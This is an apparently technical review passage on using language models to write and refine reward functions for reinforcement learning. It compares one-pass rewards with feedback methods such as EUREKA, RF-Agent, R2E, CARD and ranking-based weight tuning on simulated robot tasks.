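### How the rewards failed

From an audit of the generated functions, Wang and colleagues identify two common kinds of failure and a rarer one.

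The most damaging failure is reward flooding, where small rewards at every step add up to more than the reward for completing the task. One function for DoorKey-8×8 gave 0.02 for each step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles, collected a high total reward and reached the goal about 5% of the time. Another generated function gave 0.2 for picking up the key, as much as the first function gave for ten steps forward.

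Some functions misused the environment by treating action numbers, such as 0 for turning left and 2 for moving forward, as compass directions, or by reading fields that didn't exist. More rarely, the bonuses were too small to guide the agent, although it was hard to tell this apart from training that had gone badly.

The paper shows one repair in full. The first reward function for one DoorKey-8×8 run gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door, and 0.01 for each step the agent held the key while the door was shut. After carrying the key for 25 steps, the agent had earned as much as it would for opening the door, and opening the door ended the per-step reward. The held drawer handle example has the same problem. In the test run, the policy succeeded 29% of the time.

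The model's first revision dropped the holding bonus and rewarded the agent for getting further across the grid, and success in the test run rose to 67%. The second revision raised the bonuses, and success rose to 78%. The final version removed the continuing bonuses for exploration and penalized the agent after 60 steps without movement. Success reached 99% after full training with this version.

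### Is the reward really to blame?

A bad result could also come from an unlucky training run. If J is the final performance and f is the reward function, the variation in J splits into two parts:

Var(J) = Var_f(E[J | f]) + E_f(Var[J | f])

The first part is variation between reward functions, and the second is variation between training runs that share a function. Wang and colleagues estimated both by running training with all 25 combinations of five generated functions and five random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance events in a training run) in each of four environments. The table shows the share of variation from each source, with 95% intervals in brackets. The remainder includes cases where a function happened to do badly with a particular seed.

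| Environment | Reward function | Training seed | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 96% (66–100) | 0% (0–13) | 4% (0–26) |
| KeyCorridor | 50% (0–90) | 0% (0–51) | 50% (6–94) |
| Reacher | 19% (0–70) | 23% (0–100) | 57% (0–86) |
| Hopper | 7% (0–63) | 30% (0–81) | 63% (13–93) |

On DoorKey-8×8, almost all the variation in results came from which reward function the model wrote. A simpler check supports this, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points across ten seeds using one function and 47.5 points across ten functions using one seed. The intervals for the other three environments are too wide to conclude much. But if the estimates for Reacher and Hopper are roughly right, a better reward would remove only a small part of the variation there.

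Extra training doesn't explain the gain from revision. The refined condition used up to 4,500 episodes, including the test runs, against 3,000 for the others. With 4,500 episodes, one-pass rewards reached only 57.9% on DoorKey-8×8. On KeyCorridor they improved to 54.8%, still well short of the refined condition's 86.7%.

The content of the feedback needs more care, because the revision prompt also contained a short list of common mistakes. It advised against per-step bonuses, explained the action numbers and warned that small bonuses may be too weak. Wang and colleagues separated the ingredients on two tasks:

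| What the model got when revising | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate and average reward only | 68.6 ± 38.9 | 11.5 ± 10.1 |
| The same, plus the list of common mistakes | 87.6 ± 30.6 | 70.7 ± 42.9 |
| The same, plus warnings triggered by the test run | 97.6 ± 3.0 | 86.7 ± 28.5 |

Numbers alone helped the model little, and on KeyCorridor the rewards it wrote with them did worse than those written in one pass. The list accounts for most of the improvement, and ten runs are too few to tell whether the triggered warnings added anything. So part of the apparent gain from feedback came from better instructions, which could have gone into the first prompt. But the list reflects what the audit found in earlier rewards, so it also contains feedback that people passed on to the model.

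The KeyCorridor result also looks less reliable after the paper's reruns. In five smaller experiments that repeated the standard refined procedure, with three to five runs each, average success on KeyCorridor ranged from 35% to 71%, compared with 86.7% in the main test. The DoorKey-8×8 result is more reliable, with average success between 93% and 100% in the same five experiments. Some changes that should have lowered success on KeyCorridor seemed to raise it. Success rose from 71% to 100% without the warning about reward hacking, and from 55% to 87% without the text descriptions of events. Removing the warning may have stopped false alarms, but the reruns vary so much that it is hard to be sure either change helped.

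### When feedback misleads

On the two running tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper, revision didn't help, and the original version of the revision step probably did harm. The warning about reward hacking appeared whenever the average reward was above 0.5 and success was below 20%. Neither task has a test of success, so the program recorded 0% every time, while the reward on HalfCheetah reached about 2,000. In every round the model was told that the agent was exploiting the reward, and in response the model removed terms that had been working.

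Wang and colleagues then replaced this rule with one that looks at whether reward rises or falls during the test run. The false alarms stopped, but the results hardly changed. HalfCheetah reached 2,215, against 2,190 with one-pass rewards and 2,040 with the faulty warnings. Hopper reached 472, slightly below the 485 of one-pass rewards. (The corrected version had six runs per task and the others had ten.)

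Hopper's main problem was too little training. With its ordinary reward, performance rose from 453 after 1,000 episodes to 882 after 1,600. The refined method with the faulty warnings also used 1,600 episodes in total, but it used 600 of them for test runs whose policies it discarded, and it reached 525. Getting feedback from training takes training time, and here more training helped more than the feedback did. We can learn little from a test this short about how much revision could help a running robot with a realistic amount of training.

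### Evidence from simulated hands

Yang and colleagues ran tests closer to robot manipulation, using 20 tasks with simulated human-like hands. The rewards that DeepSeek V3.2 wrote in one pass had near-zero success on the harder tasks, such as lifting a pot with two hands or handling a kettle, even though the model had the environment's source code and wrote 16 candidate functions for each task.

They also counted failures among the rewards produced by Ma and colleagues' *EUREKA* and by URDP, a later system that revises code and tunes numbers. With *EUREKA*, 21.2% of rewards gave so little guidance that both reward and success stayed near zero throughout training, and policies gamed another 10.4%. For URDP the figures were 12.6% and 4.7%. These figures show that bad rewards are common enough for a system to need some way of finding them, though they aren't failure rates for rewards written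 in one pass, because both systems use feedback.

Another of their tests involves no training. People steered a physical robot through three tasks, with 25 successful and 25 failed attempts at each. The researchers then paired successful attempts with failed ones and checked how often a reward function gave the successful one the higher average reward. One-pass rewards did so 62.5% of the time for picking up a cube, 47.9% for lifting a pot and 51.3% for opening scissors. The last two scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing. A policy may still fail to learn from a reward that passes this test, but it is less likely to learn from one that fails.

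Yang and colleagues' method reaches 85% average success on six unseen tasks without revising its rewards, but this doesn't contradict the open-loop argument, because the rewards depend on a map built from earlier training runs on 14 other tasks. When the researchers had the language model guess the map from the task description instead, average success fell to 9%. The comparison may exaggerate the value of the data, since the prompt requires the model to leave out any term that the map doesn't support, and a wrong map could be worse than none.

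### Better prompts and stronger models

Most of the failures so far come from short prompts or from models that are no longer the strongest. A good enough model with a complete prompt might get the reward right the first time. Wang and colleagues tested this on DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor with Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's larger Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The new prompt explained all seven actions, every part of the observation and every available field, and gave general advice on avoiding the known mistakes. Each refined run began with the same function and seed as its one-pass partner, so the two differed only in the refinement after the first draft.

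| Model | Task | One-pass | Refined | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2 ± 41.8 | 94.6 ± 6.3 | +15.4 (−5.5 to 43.8) |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1 ± 44.3 | 46.5 ± 37.5 | −5.6 (−40.3 to 30.5) |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1 ± 28.1 | 99.9 ± 0.3 | +8.8 (−0.3 to 26.7) |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2 ± 21.8 | 99.9 ± 0.3 | +15.7 (3.7 to 29.4) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5 ± 1.6 | 99.6 ± 0.7 | +0.1 (−0.8 to 1.3) |
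| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7 ± 39.9 | 77.9 ± 37.4 | +15.2 (−25.1 to 51.9) |

The objection is partly right. The better prompt alone raised Haiku's one-pass rewards from 58% to 79% on DoorKey-8×8 and from 31% to 52% on KeyCorridor, though the KeyCorridor gain is well within the noise. Errors about action numbers and missing fields disappeared. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved DoorKey-8×8 on the first attempt, so there was nothing to fix.

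None of the six differences is statistically significant after correction for making six comparisons, but this is only weak evidence that revision doesn't help. For Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, revision improved four runs and left six unchanged. The paper's test calculates how often chance alone would produce differences all in one direction, and with four changed runs the lowest possible p-value is 2/2⁴ = 0.125. To pass the corrected threshold, at least eight of the ten runs would have had to change, all in the same direction. When the one-pass reward already works in most runs, ten runs therefore can't show that revision helps, even if it fixes every failure.

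The individual figures suggest that a stronger model writes bad rewards less often, but that those rewards can still be very bad. For Opus 5 on DoorKey-8×8, the one-pass mean and standard deviation are consistent with nine runs at 100% and one at about 11%. A user who trained a single policy on a single reward would have to test the policy to find out whether the reward was good, and that test is itself a form of feedback.

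These grid worlds are also a favorable test for a strong model, because their code is public and Wang and colleagues can't rule out that it was in the models' training data. A newly built robot doesn't offer that advantage. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) used GPT-6 Astra to create skills for four robots with legs, two of which the model had designed itself. In one task, the robot lost its balance and its legs rotated outward when the reference motion was generated once and never revised. The robot also failed, after lifting its rear leg, when rewards were revised in the manner of *EUREKA*. The comparison therefore doesn't clearly favor feedback, but it does show that a single pass can fail even with one of the strongest models of late 2026. In a separate test without instructions on how to proceed, GPT-6 Astra still introduced reference motions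 and refined them.

### Choosing among several rewards

If one-pass rewards are hit-or-miss, an obvious remedy is to write several and keep the best. Wang and colleagues had Haiku write three independent functions with the original short prompt, gave each a 500-episode test run, and trained fully on the winner. Success on DoorKey-8×8 rose from 58.3% to 92.3%. This is about what chance predicts. If 58.3% of functions work, the probability that at least one of three works is

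1 − (1 − 0.583)³ = 0.93

The best of three reached 60.1% on KeyCorridor, roughly double the one-pass figure, and 24.3% on UnlockPickup, the same as revision. Revision averaged higher on DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor, but ten runs were too few to establish a difference between the two methods on any of the three tasks.

Choosing the best of several candidate rewards relies on feedback, although it is sometimes presented as a way of doing without it. The language model never learns how its rewards performed, but somebody has to train a policy on each candidate and measure its success, so only the writing is open-loop. The same is true of the best-of-N scoring by Yu and colleagues and perhaps of some results labelled "zero-shot". Yang and colleagues count 16 candidates written before any training as a single zero-shot pass, and if they report the best of the 16, that figure also depends on selection.

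Wang and colleagues also tested a combination of selection and revision. Haiku, now with the complete prompt, wrote two functions, and a test run picked the better one. The model then revised it twice using only the performance figures, and full training used the best function found. With the same number of model calls and episodes as the standard refined method, this reached 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8 against 94.6%, and 61.7% on KeyCorridor against 46.5%. Neither difference is statistically clear, but the results give no sign that detailed warnings work better than a simple mixture of selection and revision.

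Selection and revision differ most when good rewards are rare. If 5% of a model's rewards work, three attempts have only a 14% chance of including one that works, and reaching a 90% chance takes 45 attempts, each with its own training run. Ma and colleagues found that on robot tasks, for the same number of reward functions, revising earlier ones did better than writing more first drafts. If a model makes the same mistake every time, such as giving every term a weight of 1.0, more drafts won't help, and a person or a program has to change the code or its numbers in response to what the robot did.

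## Feedback by rewriting the reward code

*EUREKA* (Ma et al., 2023) has GPT-4 write the reward code and rewrite it after each round of training. A simulator running on graphics processors made it practical to train many policies at once. Researchers still compare newer systems with *EUREKA*.

### How EUREKA works

The first prompt contains a description of the task, sometimes only one sentence long, and the part of the simulator's source code that computes the robot's observations. A script extracts this code automatically, which saves money and keeps the prompt within GPT-4's length limit. Nobody has to write reward templates or a summary of the environment. The prompt also includes general advice on writing rewards and an instruction that the reward function must return the value of each reward term along with the total.

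Each round then has five steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently from the same prompt.
2. The system trains one policy on each function that runs without an error.
3. It scores each policy by the success measure, which people have written in advance. For the drawer, this is whether the drawer is open by more than 39 cm.
4. It picks the function whose policy scored highest and writes a text summary of how that policy's training went.
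5. GPT-4 receives this function and the summary, and writes the next 16 functions.

Writing 16 functions at once makes it likely that at least one will run without crashing. Even if each function had an independent 50% chance of crashing, all 16 would crash in only about one round in 65,000. In every environment Ma and colleagues tried, at least one function ran in the first round.

The summary, called "reward reflection", lists the value of each reward term at about ten points during training, along with its maximum, mean and minimum. It gives the same figures for the success measure and the length of the attempts. The prompt also includes advice on reading these figures. If success stays near zero, the model should rewrite the whole function. It should rescale, rewrite or drop a term that hardly changes, and shrink one that is much larger than the others.

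A run of five rounds produces 80 reward functions. Ma and colleagues ran the search five times from scratch, so a single task could involve training 400 policies. They then trained five new policies on the final reward to measure how good it was.

The prompt keeps only the latest winning function and its summary, so each round builds on the previous round's winner, even if an earlier round produced something better. At the end, the system returns the best function from any round.

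### What the model changes

Ma and colleagues illustrate the possible edits with a reward for a simulated hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation:

| Kind of edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A changed number | exp(−20 · rotation error) | exp(−30 · rotation error) |
| A changed formula | Distance from the object to the nearest fingertip | exp(−10 · distance), kept between 0 and 1 |
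| A new term | None | A penalty on spinning the object faster than a threshold |

The changed formula corrects a serious mistake in the first version, which added the distance itself to the reward. The hand therefore earned more reward by keeping its fingers away from the object. Tuning a positive weight could not have fixed this, because the term had the wrong sign.

The new term contains a mistake of its own. For a spinning speed ω above the threshold of 0.5, the printed code computes the penalty as

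exp(−5 · (ω − 0.5))

The penalty is close to 1 just above the threshold but only 0.007 at a speed of 1.5, so it barely discourages spinning the object very fast. A worked example in the paper's appendix has the same flaw with different numbers. In that example, the average number of targets the hand reached in a row still rose from 9.29 to 10.43 after the edit. Separate training runs on this task typically differ by about that much, so the rise is weak evidence that the edit helped. Because the loop checks only the score, it can keep a term that does the opposite of what GPT-4 intended if the score happens to rise.

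A second example shows the summary's usefulness more clearly. A reward for making a human-shaped robot run contained the terms exp(speed) and exp(torso height). During training, the speed term rose from 1 to 204, while the height term stayed at about 3.3. This imbalance is easy to miss in the code but obvious in the logged values. GPT-4 divided the speed by 5 inside the exponential, which lowers the term from 148 to 2.7 at a speed of 5. It also rescaled the height term and added a penalty on large motor commands. The success measure rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

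However, the advice about flat terms can be wrong. In the appendix's hand example, the rotation term stayed at about 0.3 for nearly all of training, while the number of targets reached in a row rose from 0.8 to 8.8. The simulator sets a new target whenever the hand reaches one, so the average error doesn't have to fall as the hand improves. GPT-4 left the term unchanged, which was probably right.

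### Results with GPT-4

Ma and colleagues tested *EUREKA* on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Nine of the tasks were standard ones from Nvidia's IsaacGym simulator, and the other 20 used a pair of human-like hands. The team compared *EUREKA*'s rewards with those written by the researchers who designed the tasks.

They report that *EUREKA*'s rewards outperformed the experts' on 83% of the tasks. This figure seems to include ties, because the detailed results describe rewards that matched or beat the experts' on all nine standard tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones, and 24 out of 29 is 83%. The average improvement was 52% on this scale:

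normalised score = (method − sparse) / |expert − sparse|

"Sparse" is the result of training on the success measure alone, so a score of 0 means a reward did no better than the sparse one, and 1 means it did as well as the expert's. Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging because a few tasks gave extreme values.

The drawer was one of them. A *EUREKA* reward for it scored 11.98. Two of its terms rewarded bringing the gripper and its fingers to the handle, and a third equaled exp(20 · drawer opening). The first two can't exceed 1 each, while the third grows from 1 with the drawer shut to about 2,400 at 39 cm. Zeng and colleagues' one-pass drawer reward had the opposite balance. The score is also high because the expert's reward works badly on this task. Policies that other researchers later retrained on the expert's reward opened the drawer only 11%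 of the time.

Each side had an advantage in the comparison with experts. The learning algorithm's settings suited the experts' rewards, which should have helped the experts. But *EUREKA* picked its rewards from hundreds of candidates using the same success measure that decided the comparison, while the experts' rewards stayed fixed.

Ma and colleagues also tried starting the search from an expert's reward. On a task where two hands pour water from a kettle, training with the expert's reward gave a success rate of 11%, and training with the best rewrite after one round gave 91%. The researchers suspect that experts know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them into a reward. Language models that write a reward in one pass have much the same weakness.

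In one demonstration, a simulated five-fingered hand learned to spin a pen. *EUREKA* wrote a reward for turning the pen to random orientations, and the researchers trained a policy on it. They then continued training with the same reward on a fixed series of orientations that together make up a spin. The resulting policy spun the pen for many cycles in a row. Policies trained only on the first stage, or on the spin from scratch, could not complete one cycle. The generated reward was therefore not enough without this two-stage curriculum, which the researchers designed themselves.

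### How much the feedback contributes

Ma and colleagues tested whether *EUREKA* succeeds only because it trains many policies. They compared two rounds of 16 reward functions with a single round of 32 first attempts, which trains the same number of policies. The two rounds produced better rewards on both groups of tasks, so the number of attempts can't fully explain the success. The comparison doesn't show whether the training record helped, because GPT-4 also had a fairly good function to copy from in the second round.

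Another experiment kept the rewriting but removed the values of the reward terms from the summary, leaving only the success measure. The normalised score fell by 28.6% on average across the standard tasks, and by more for robots with many joints. This is plausible, since a success rate of zero doesn't show which of five terms is at fault. Wang and colleagues also found that performance figures alone helped a small model very little. But most of *EUREKA*'s advice on editing refers to the term values and is useless without them, so the 28.6% drop reflects the loss of both the values and that advice.

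More recent evidence also favours several rounds over a large first batch. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *R2E*, varied the number of rounds and the number of functions per round in a successor to *EUREKA* that uses the Chinese model Qwen3-Max. The table gives running performance for a four-legged "ant", targets reached in a row for a robot hand, and the success rate for taking the cap off a pen:

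| Rounds × functions per round | Policies trained | Ant | Hand | Pen cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 16 | 16 | 4.8 | 16.6 | 39% |
| 5 × 4 | 20 | 6.1 | 19.1 | 60% |
| 5 × 8 | 40 | 6.6 | 20.9 | 75% |
| 3 × 16 | 48 | 5.8 | 20.6 | 65% |
| 5 × 16 | 80 | 7.3 | 23.4 | 90% |

Five rounds of eight candidates did better than three rounds of 16 on all three tasks and required training fewer policies. The differences are small for the hand, and the ant's results vary widely between training runs. Still, for a fixed amount of training, it is probably better to run more rounds with fewer candidates in each.

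### What greedy rewriting wastes

*EUREKA*'s search is greedy, keeping only the current best candidate. In a run of 80 functions, only the winners of the first four rounds appear in later prompts. Training with each of the other 76 takes just as much compute but gives the language model no feedback. Some of them may contain a useful term or be one edit away from a very good reward.

Greedy rewriting can also lose progress, because each round starts from the best function of the previous round, even if an earlier round produced a better one. *MLREF* (2026) reports a case of this on Catch Abreast, a task where two hands side by side pass an object between them. *EUREKA*'s best score fell sharply after a strong first round. Averaged over 17 tasks, *EUREKA* gained from its large batches early on and then levelled off. *MLREF*'s method, which undoes edits that lower the score, improved more steadily.

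Other researchers have tried to reuse training as well as ideas. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a method that keeps a population of rewards, each with its own learning agent. From time to time, the language model rewrites the weaker rewards using the best one, and their agents continue training from a copy of the best agent instead of starting again. Another method creates a quarter of each batch of reward functions by moving a term from one saved function into another, which doesn't require calling a language model.

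### Tree search with RF-Agent

*RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps every reward function in a tree. Each node holds a function, a short description of the idea behind it, its success score and its training record. A function's children are the rewrites made from it. The system uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from programs that play board games, to decide where to grow the tree.

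To choose which function to rewrite next, the system starts at the root and moves repeatedly to the child with the highest value of

q + λ · [ √(2 · ln(N_parent + 1) / N_child) + v ]

Here q is the child's value, scaled to between 0 and 1, and each N is the number of times the search has visited a node. The square root term is a bonus for functions the search has visited less often. The last term, v, is the language model's rating of how well the reward fits an imagined expert's performance of the task. This rating helps early in the search, when every reward may have a success score of zero.

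The weight λ starts at 0.4 and shrinks to zero by the end of the search. This example leaves out the model's rating and uses a parent with 24 visits. At the start of the search, a child with one visit gets a bonus of about 1.0 and a child with 16 visits gets about 0.25, so the search picks the less-visited child unless its value is more than 0.76 lower. Halfway through, the search picks that child only if its value is less than 0.38 lower.

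The system then writes eight rewrites of the chosen function, using five kinds of instruction:

| Instruction | What the model gets besides the chosen function | Rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Change the structure, for example by adding or removing a term | Nothing | 2 |
| Change the weights and other numbers | Nothing | 2 |
| Combine terms that worked well | Some of the highest-scoring functions | 2 |
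| Work out which earlier edits helped | The function's ancestors in the tree | 1 |
| Write something with a different structure | Random functions from other branches | 1 |

After training a policy on each new function, the system updates the values on the path back to the root:

Q ← 0.3 · Q + 0.7 · (highest Q among the children)

A reward that scored only 0.2 but led to one that scored 0.8 gets a new value of 0.62. A greedy search would have dropped the first reward before finding the better one. Gao and colleagues saw this on Catch Abreast, where weak rewards led to the best one.

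They tested *RF-Agent* on 17 tasks, seven from IsaacGym and ten with two hands, and gave every method the same number of reward functions. On the IsaacGym tasks this was 80, with either GPT-4o or the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the writer. Higher numbers are better in every row, and the drawer row gives the success rate:

| Task | Expert | EUREKA, 4o-mini | RF-Agent, 4o-mini | EUREKA, 4o | RF-Agent, 4o |
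|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, running | 6.75 | 4.87 | 6.22 | 5.77 | 7.10 |
| Humanoid, running | 5.89 | 3.29 | 5.91 | 5.44 | 6.37 |
| Four-legged robot, following set speeds | −0.03 | −0.67 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Quadcopter, hovering | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Allegro hand, turning an object | 11.41 | 13.87 | 22.52 | 22.55 | 24.04 |
| Shadow hand, turning an object | 8.56 | 10.81 | 13.13 | 12.27 | 14.09 |
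| Franka arm, opening a drawer | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| **Average normalised score** | 1 | 0.63 | 1.70 | 2.00 | 2.68 |

*RF-Agent* did at least as well as *EUREKA* on every task with both models, but the drawer task inflates its lead in the averages. The expert's reward for that task is only 0.07 better than the sparse one, and the normalised score divides each method's gain over the sparse reward by this difference. *RF-Agent*'s 0.79 therefore becomes 10.7, and *EUREKA*'s 0.52 becomes 6.9. On the other six tasks, *RF-Agent* averages 1.34 against *EUREKA*'s 1.19 with GPT-4o, and 1.25 against 0.83 with GPT-4o-mini.

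The better search therefore helped the weaker model most, possibly because a strong model produces good rewrites often enough for a greedy search to find them. The gain on the drawer task, from 52% to 79%, would matter a lot in practice, but its size is uncertain because the standard deviations are about 20 points.

For the two-handed tasks, each method could use GPT-4o-mini to write up to 512 reward functions. Where the expert's reward worked well, *RF-Agent* matched or slightly exceeded the expert's success, but *EUREKA* had less than half of it on some tasks, such as stacking blocks or opening a bottle. Where the expert's reward worked poorly, both systems did well, and *RF-Agent* was usually ahead. *EUREKA* had much better results on tasks like these in 2023, when GPT-4 wrote its code.

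Reward functions for common benchmarks might have been in the models' training data, so Gao and colleagues also invented two tasks for the ant: lying down on its back, and running to a checkpoint and returning. *RF-Agent* scored 0.73 on the first task and 0.82 on the second, while *EUREKA* scored 0.64 and 0.52.

*RF-Agent* seems to need both small edits to single functions and information from the rest of the tree. With only the two instructions that look at a single function, performance fell by 18% on the ant and 16% on the Allegro hand. With only the instructions that combine good functions or review past edits, it fell by 22% and 15%. Even with only single-function edits, *RF-Agent* scored 18.8 on the Allegro hand, compared with *EUREKA*'s 13.9, so keeping the whole tree probably helps as well. *RF-Agent* does not reduce the number of policies to train, which Gao and colleagues name as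 the method's main limitation.

### Separate roles for exploring and refining

Chang and colleagues' *R2E* replaces the tree with a pool of the five best functions found so far and uses three prompts: Explorer for unusual new terms, Guardian for cautious improvements to the best function, and Evolver for combining two functions from the pool. The Explorer prompt produces 12 of the 16 functions in the second round and none in the last, when the other two produce eight each.

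On six IsaacGym tasks with Qwen3-Max, *R2E* had an average normalised score of 2.49, compared with 2.15 for *RF-Agent* and 1.46 for *EUREKA*. The drawer task inflates these averages too, and without it they are about 1.36, 1.26 and 1.13. On that task, *R2E*'s policies succeeded every time in all five training runs, while *EUREKA*'s succeeded 38% of the time. *R2E* also had the highest average success on the eight two-handed tasks tested.

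One of these tasks, lifting a pot with two hands, shows how the roles can work together. All the first-round rewards scored zero. The one printed in the paper rewarded the robot at every step for keeping the pot still, even before the robot had lifted it. The Explorer's version rewarded stillness only near the goal and added a reward for upward speed. A similar term had made training collapse in Yang and colleagues' tests, but here the Guardian capped the speed and lowered the term's weight, and performance rose sharply. The Guardian also changed several other numbers, so the cap may not explain the improvement.

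### Planning the task before writing the reward

A better search helps little if the model misinterprets the task. In *Reward Evolution with Graph-of-Thoughts* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o draws up a graph of the task before it writes any reward code. The nodes are stages of the task, such as "button unpressed", and the edges describe what the robot must do to get from one stage to the next. After training, a vision-language model (Gemini 1.5 Pro) takes videos of the robot as input, describes what went wrong and suggests changes to the reward.

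On ten household tasks, average success rose from 42% with the original generated rewards to 75%. Lamp switching improved from 57.5% after two rounds to 80% after eight. Without the graph, success hardly improved on the two tasks that Yao and colleagues show, picking up a cube and opening a cabinet door. They also report a failure on the cabinet drawer, where success peaked at 100% and then declined with further training. They suspect the vision-language model misread the videos. If so, the wrong feedback must have led to a flawed reward, since the reward code doesn't change while a policy is training.

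### Checking a rewrite before training on it

Most of the computation in rewriting rewards goes into training policies on rewards that turn out to be bad. CARD, the system in Sun, Liu and colleagues' *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024), is designed to catch some of these rewards before training. It trains a policy on the first reward and saves its successful and failed rollouts. When the model rewrites the reward, CARD applies the new code to the saved rollouts and checks whether the successful ones get more reward per step than the failed ones. If fewer than about 80% do, CARD skips training and gives the model feedback on what went wrong. It compares reward per step because failed attempts often run longer and can collect more in total.

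With GPT-4 writing the code, CARD matched or beat *EUREKA* on all 12 tasks tested. It needed three model calls per task, while *EUREKA* needed 96 by the paper's count. CARD did about as well as or better than the experts' rewards on ten of the 12 tasks.

The check has two weaknesses. It needs some successful rollouts, so it can't help if the first reward never produces any. Even a sparse reward also passes it perfectly, so a rewrite could pass just by adding a large bonus for success. In the paper's worked example, unlocking a door, the second rewrite added such a bonus, but it also improved the term for closing the gripper, and success rose considerably.

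### When rewriting doesn't help

The first rewrite in the same door example had no effect. The model added a rotation term and adjusted the weights, then removed the rotation term in the next round. Sun and colleagues also tried a third rewrite on nine tasks. It helped on two difficult ones, but performance fell considerably on pressing a handle from the side and turning a faucet. They think the model may make unnecessary changes once a reward is good. A user who can't tell whether a reward is already good should at least keep the old version.

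Bold edits are especially likely to fail. On the Allegro hand, reward functions with bold edits from *R2E*'s Explorer averaged 4.9, while those with cautious edits from its Guardian averaged 18.8. Bold edits are still worth trying, because removing the Explorer made the final rewards worse, but the search must be able to discard a failed edit and return to an earlier reward function.

Luck in training also makes scores fluctuate between rounds. *EUREKA* trains only one policy per candidate, so it partly selects for lucky runs. If all 16 functions in a round were equally good, the winner's score would on average still be about 1.8 standard deviations above its true level. Training several policies per function would reduce this error but multiply the computation needed. The same uncertainty affects comparisons between papers. *EUREKA* did clearly better than the expert on the Shadow hand in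 Gao and colleagues' tests, but worse than the expert in Chang and colleagues' tests, which used a different language model. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes BIRD, a more careful comparison that implements 14 methods of this kind and reruns six published ones with equal budgets.

Some problems don't appear in the training summary. A list of term values can show that a robot is running fast, but not that it is flailing its arms. *RDA* (2026) compares *EUREKA*'s numerical summary with a visual analysis of the trained robot's behavior, using GPT-5 for both. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite*, the visual method scored 0.70 for following the instruction on simulated humanoid tasks, and *EUREKA* scored 0.47. Another model, GPT-4.1, gave these scores.

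Rewriting reward code from feedback is still useful with stronger language models, but some recent tests of it are very small. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* used GPT-6 Astra in a *EUREKA*-style comparison with two rounds of two reward functions each. One original *EUREKA* run trained robots with 20 times as many functions, so the robot's failure in the smaller test is only weak evidence against rewriting.

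Rewriting is also an inefficient way to tune numbers. A model that changes a weight from 1.0 to 1.2 is guessing, and each guess takes another training run to test. A rewrite that adds the right term can score badly because the term's weight is wrong, and a greedy search will then discard the term. One of the successors in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* therefore uses the language model only for the reward's structure and fits the numbers separately, using comparisons between pieces of the robot's behaviour.

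## Feedback by tuning the reward's numbers from rankings

In Zeng and colleagues' method, GPT-4 writes the reward function once, with every weight and threshold as an argument. While the robot trains, GPT-4 ranks its attempts from best to worst, and a statistical algorithm adjusts the arguments so that the reward matches those rankings. The rest of the code stays the same. Zeng and colleagues call this self-alignment because the same model writes the reward and ranks the attempts.

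### One round of tuning

The method trains the policy in an inner loop and updates the reward in an outer loop. The details below come from the 2023 version of the project, in which Zeng and Xu published the prompts and settings.

1. The robot trains under the current reward for 10,000 steps.
2. The program collects rollouts. Five come from the latest policy. For the rest, it sorts stored experience into ten bins by reward and draws one sample from each bin that isn't empty, so that bad attempts appear alongside good ones.
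3. It turns each rollout into a line of text with the final values of the quantities in the reward function. One line for a pushing task gives the distance from gripper to object as 0.0235, the distance from object to goal as 0.1833, and no collision.
4. The language model reads these lines, picks out the successful attempts, groups similar failures and ranks the groups.
5. The program ranks the same rollouts by their total reward.
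6. It takes every pair on which the two rankings disagree, adds an equal number of pairs on which they agree, and searches for numbers that make the model's ranking more probable.
7. The policy continues training with the new numbers.

The policy doesn't start again when the reward's numbers change. Old experience also stays useful, because the program stores the measured quantities instead of the rewards and recalculates the rewards after each change.

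Zeng and Xu ask for a ranking because language models are poor at producing numbers. Scoring attempts would require the model to quantify how much better a drawer open by 20 cm is than one open by 10 cm, using the same scale in every call, while ranking them only requires it to identify 20 cm as better. One-pass rewards already show this kind of knowledge, since they usually contain the right quantities with the right signs.

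The grouping in step 4 keeps the model from ranking attempts that are nearly the same. Zeng and Xu found that the model sometimes got the order wrong when values differed by about 0.001. In their example, five attempts to push a pair of scissors ended between 12.6 and 18.3 cm from the goal. The model formed three groups and ranked one attempt from each, which gives three ordered pairs out of a possible ten. The groups are rough, since the best attempt was 1.43 cm from the next group, while the attempts inside that group differed by 1.37 cm.

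### How a ranking changes a weight

The link between rankings and rewards is again the Bradley-Terry model. If D is the total reward of rollout A minus that of rollout B, the formula for human comparisons simplifies to

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−β·D)]

Zeng and Xu set β, the reliability of the judge, at 0.9. With this setting, the formula gives a rollout that leads by one point only a 71% chance of winning. But totals over a long attempt often differ by many points, which brings the chance close to 100%.

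The invented drawer reward shows what this does to a weight. One policy held the handle without pulling, and the other pulled but sometimes slipped off. A language model that reads the final drawer positions would rank pulling above holding. The total over 100 steps is 67 − 10w for pulling and 100 − 30w for holding, where w is the weight on the distance the drawer still has to open:

| w | Total for pulling | Total for holding | Modelled probability that pulling ranks higher |
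|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 70 | about 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.5 | 52 | 55 | 6% |
| 1.65 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 50% |
| 1.8 | 49 | 46 | 94% |
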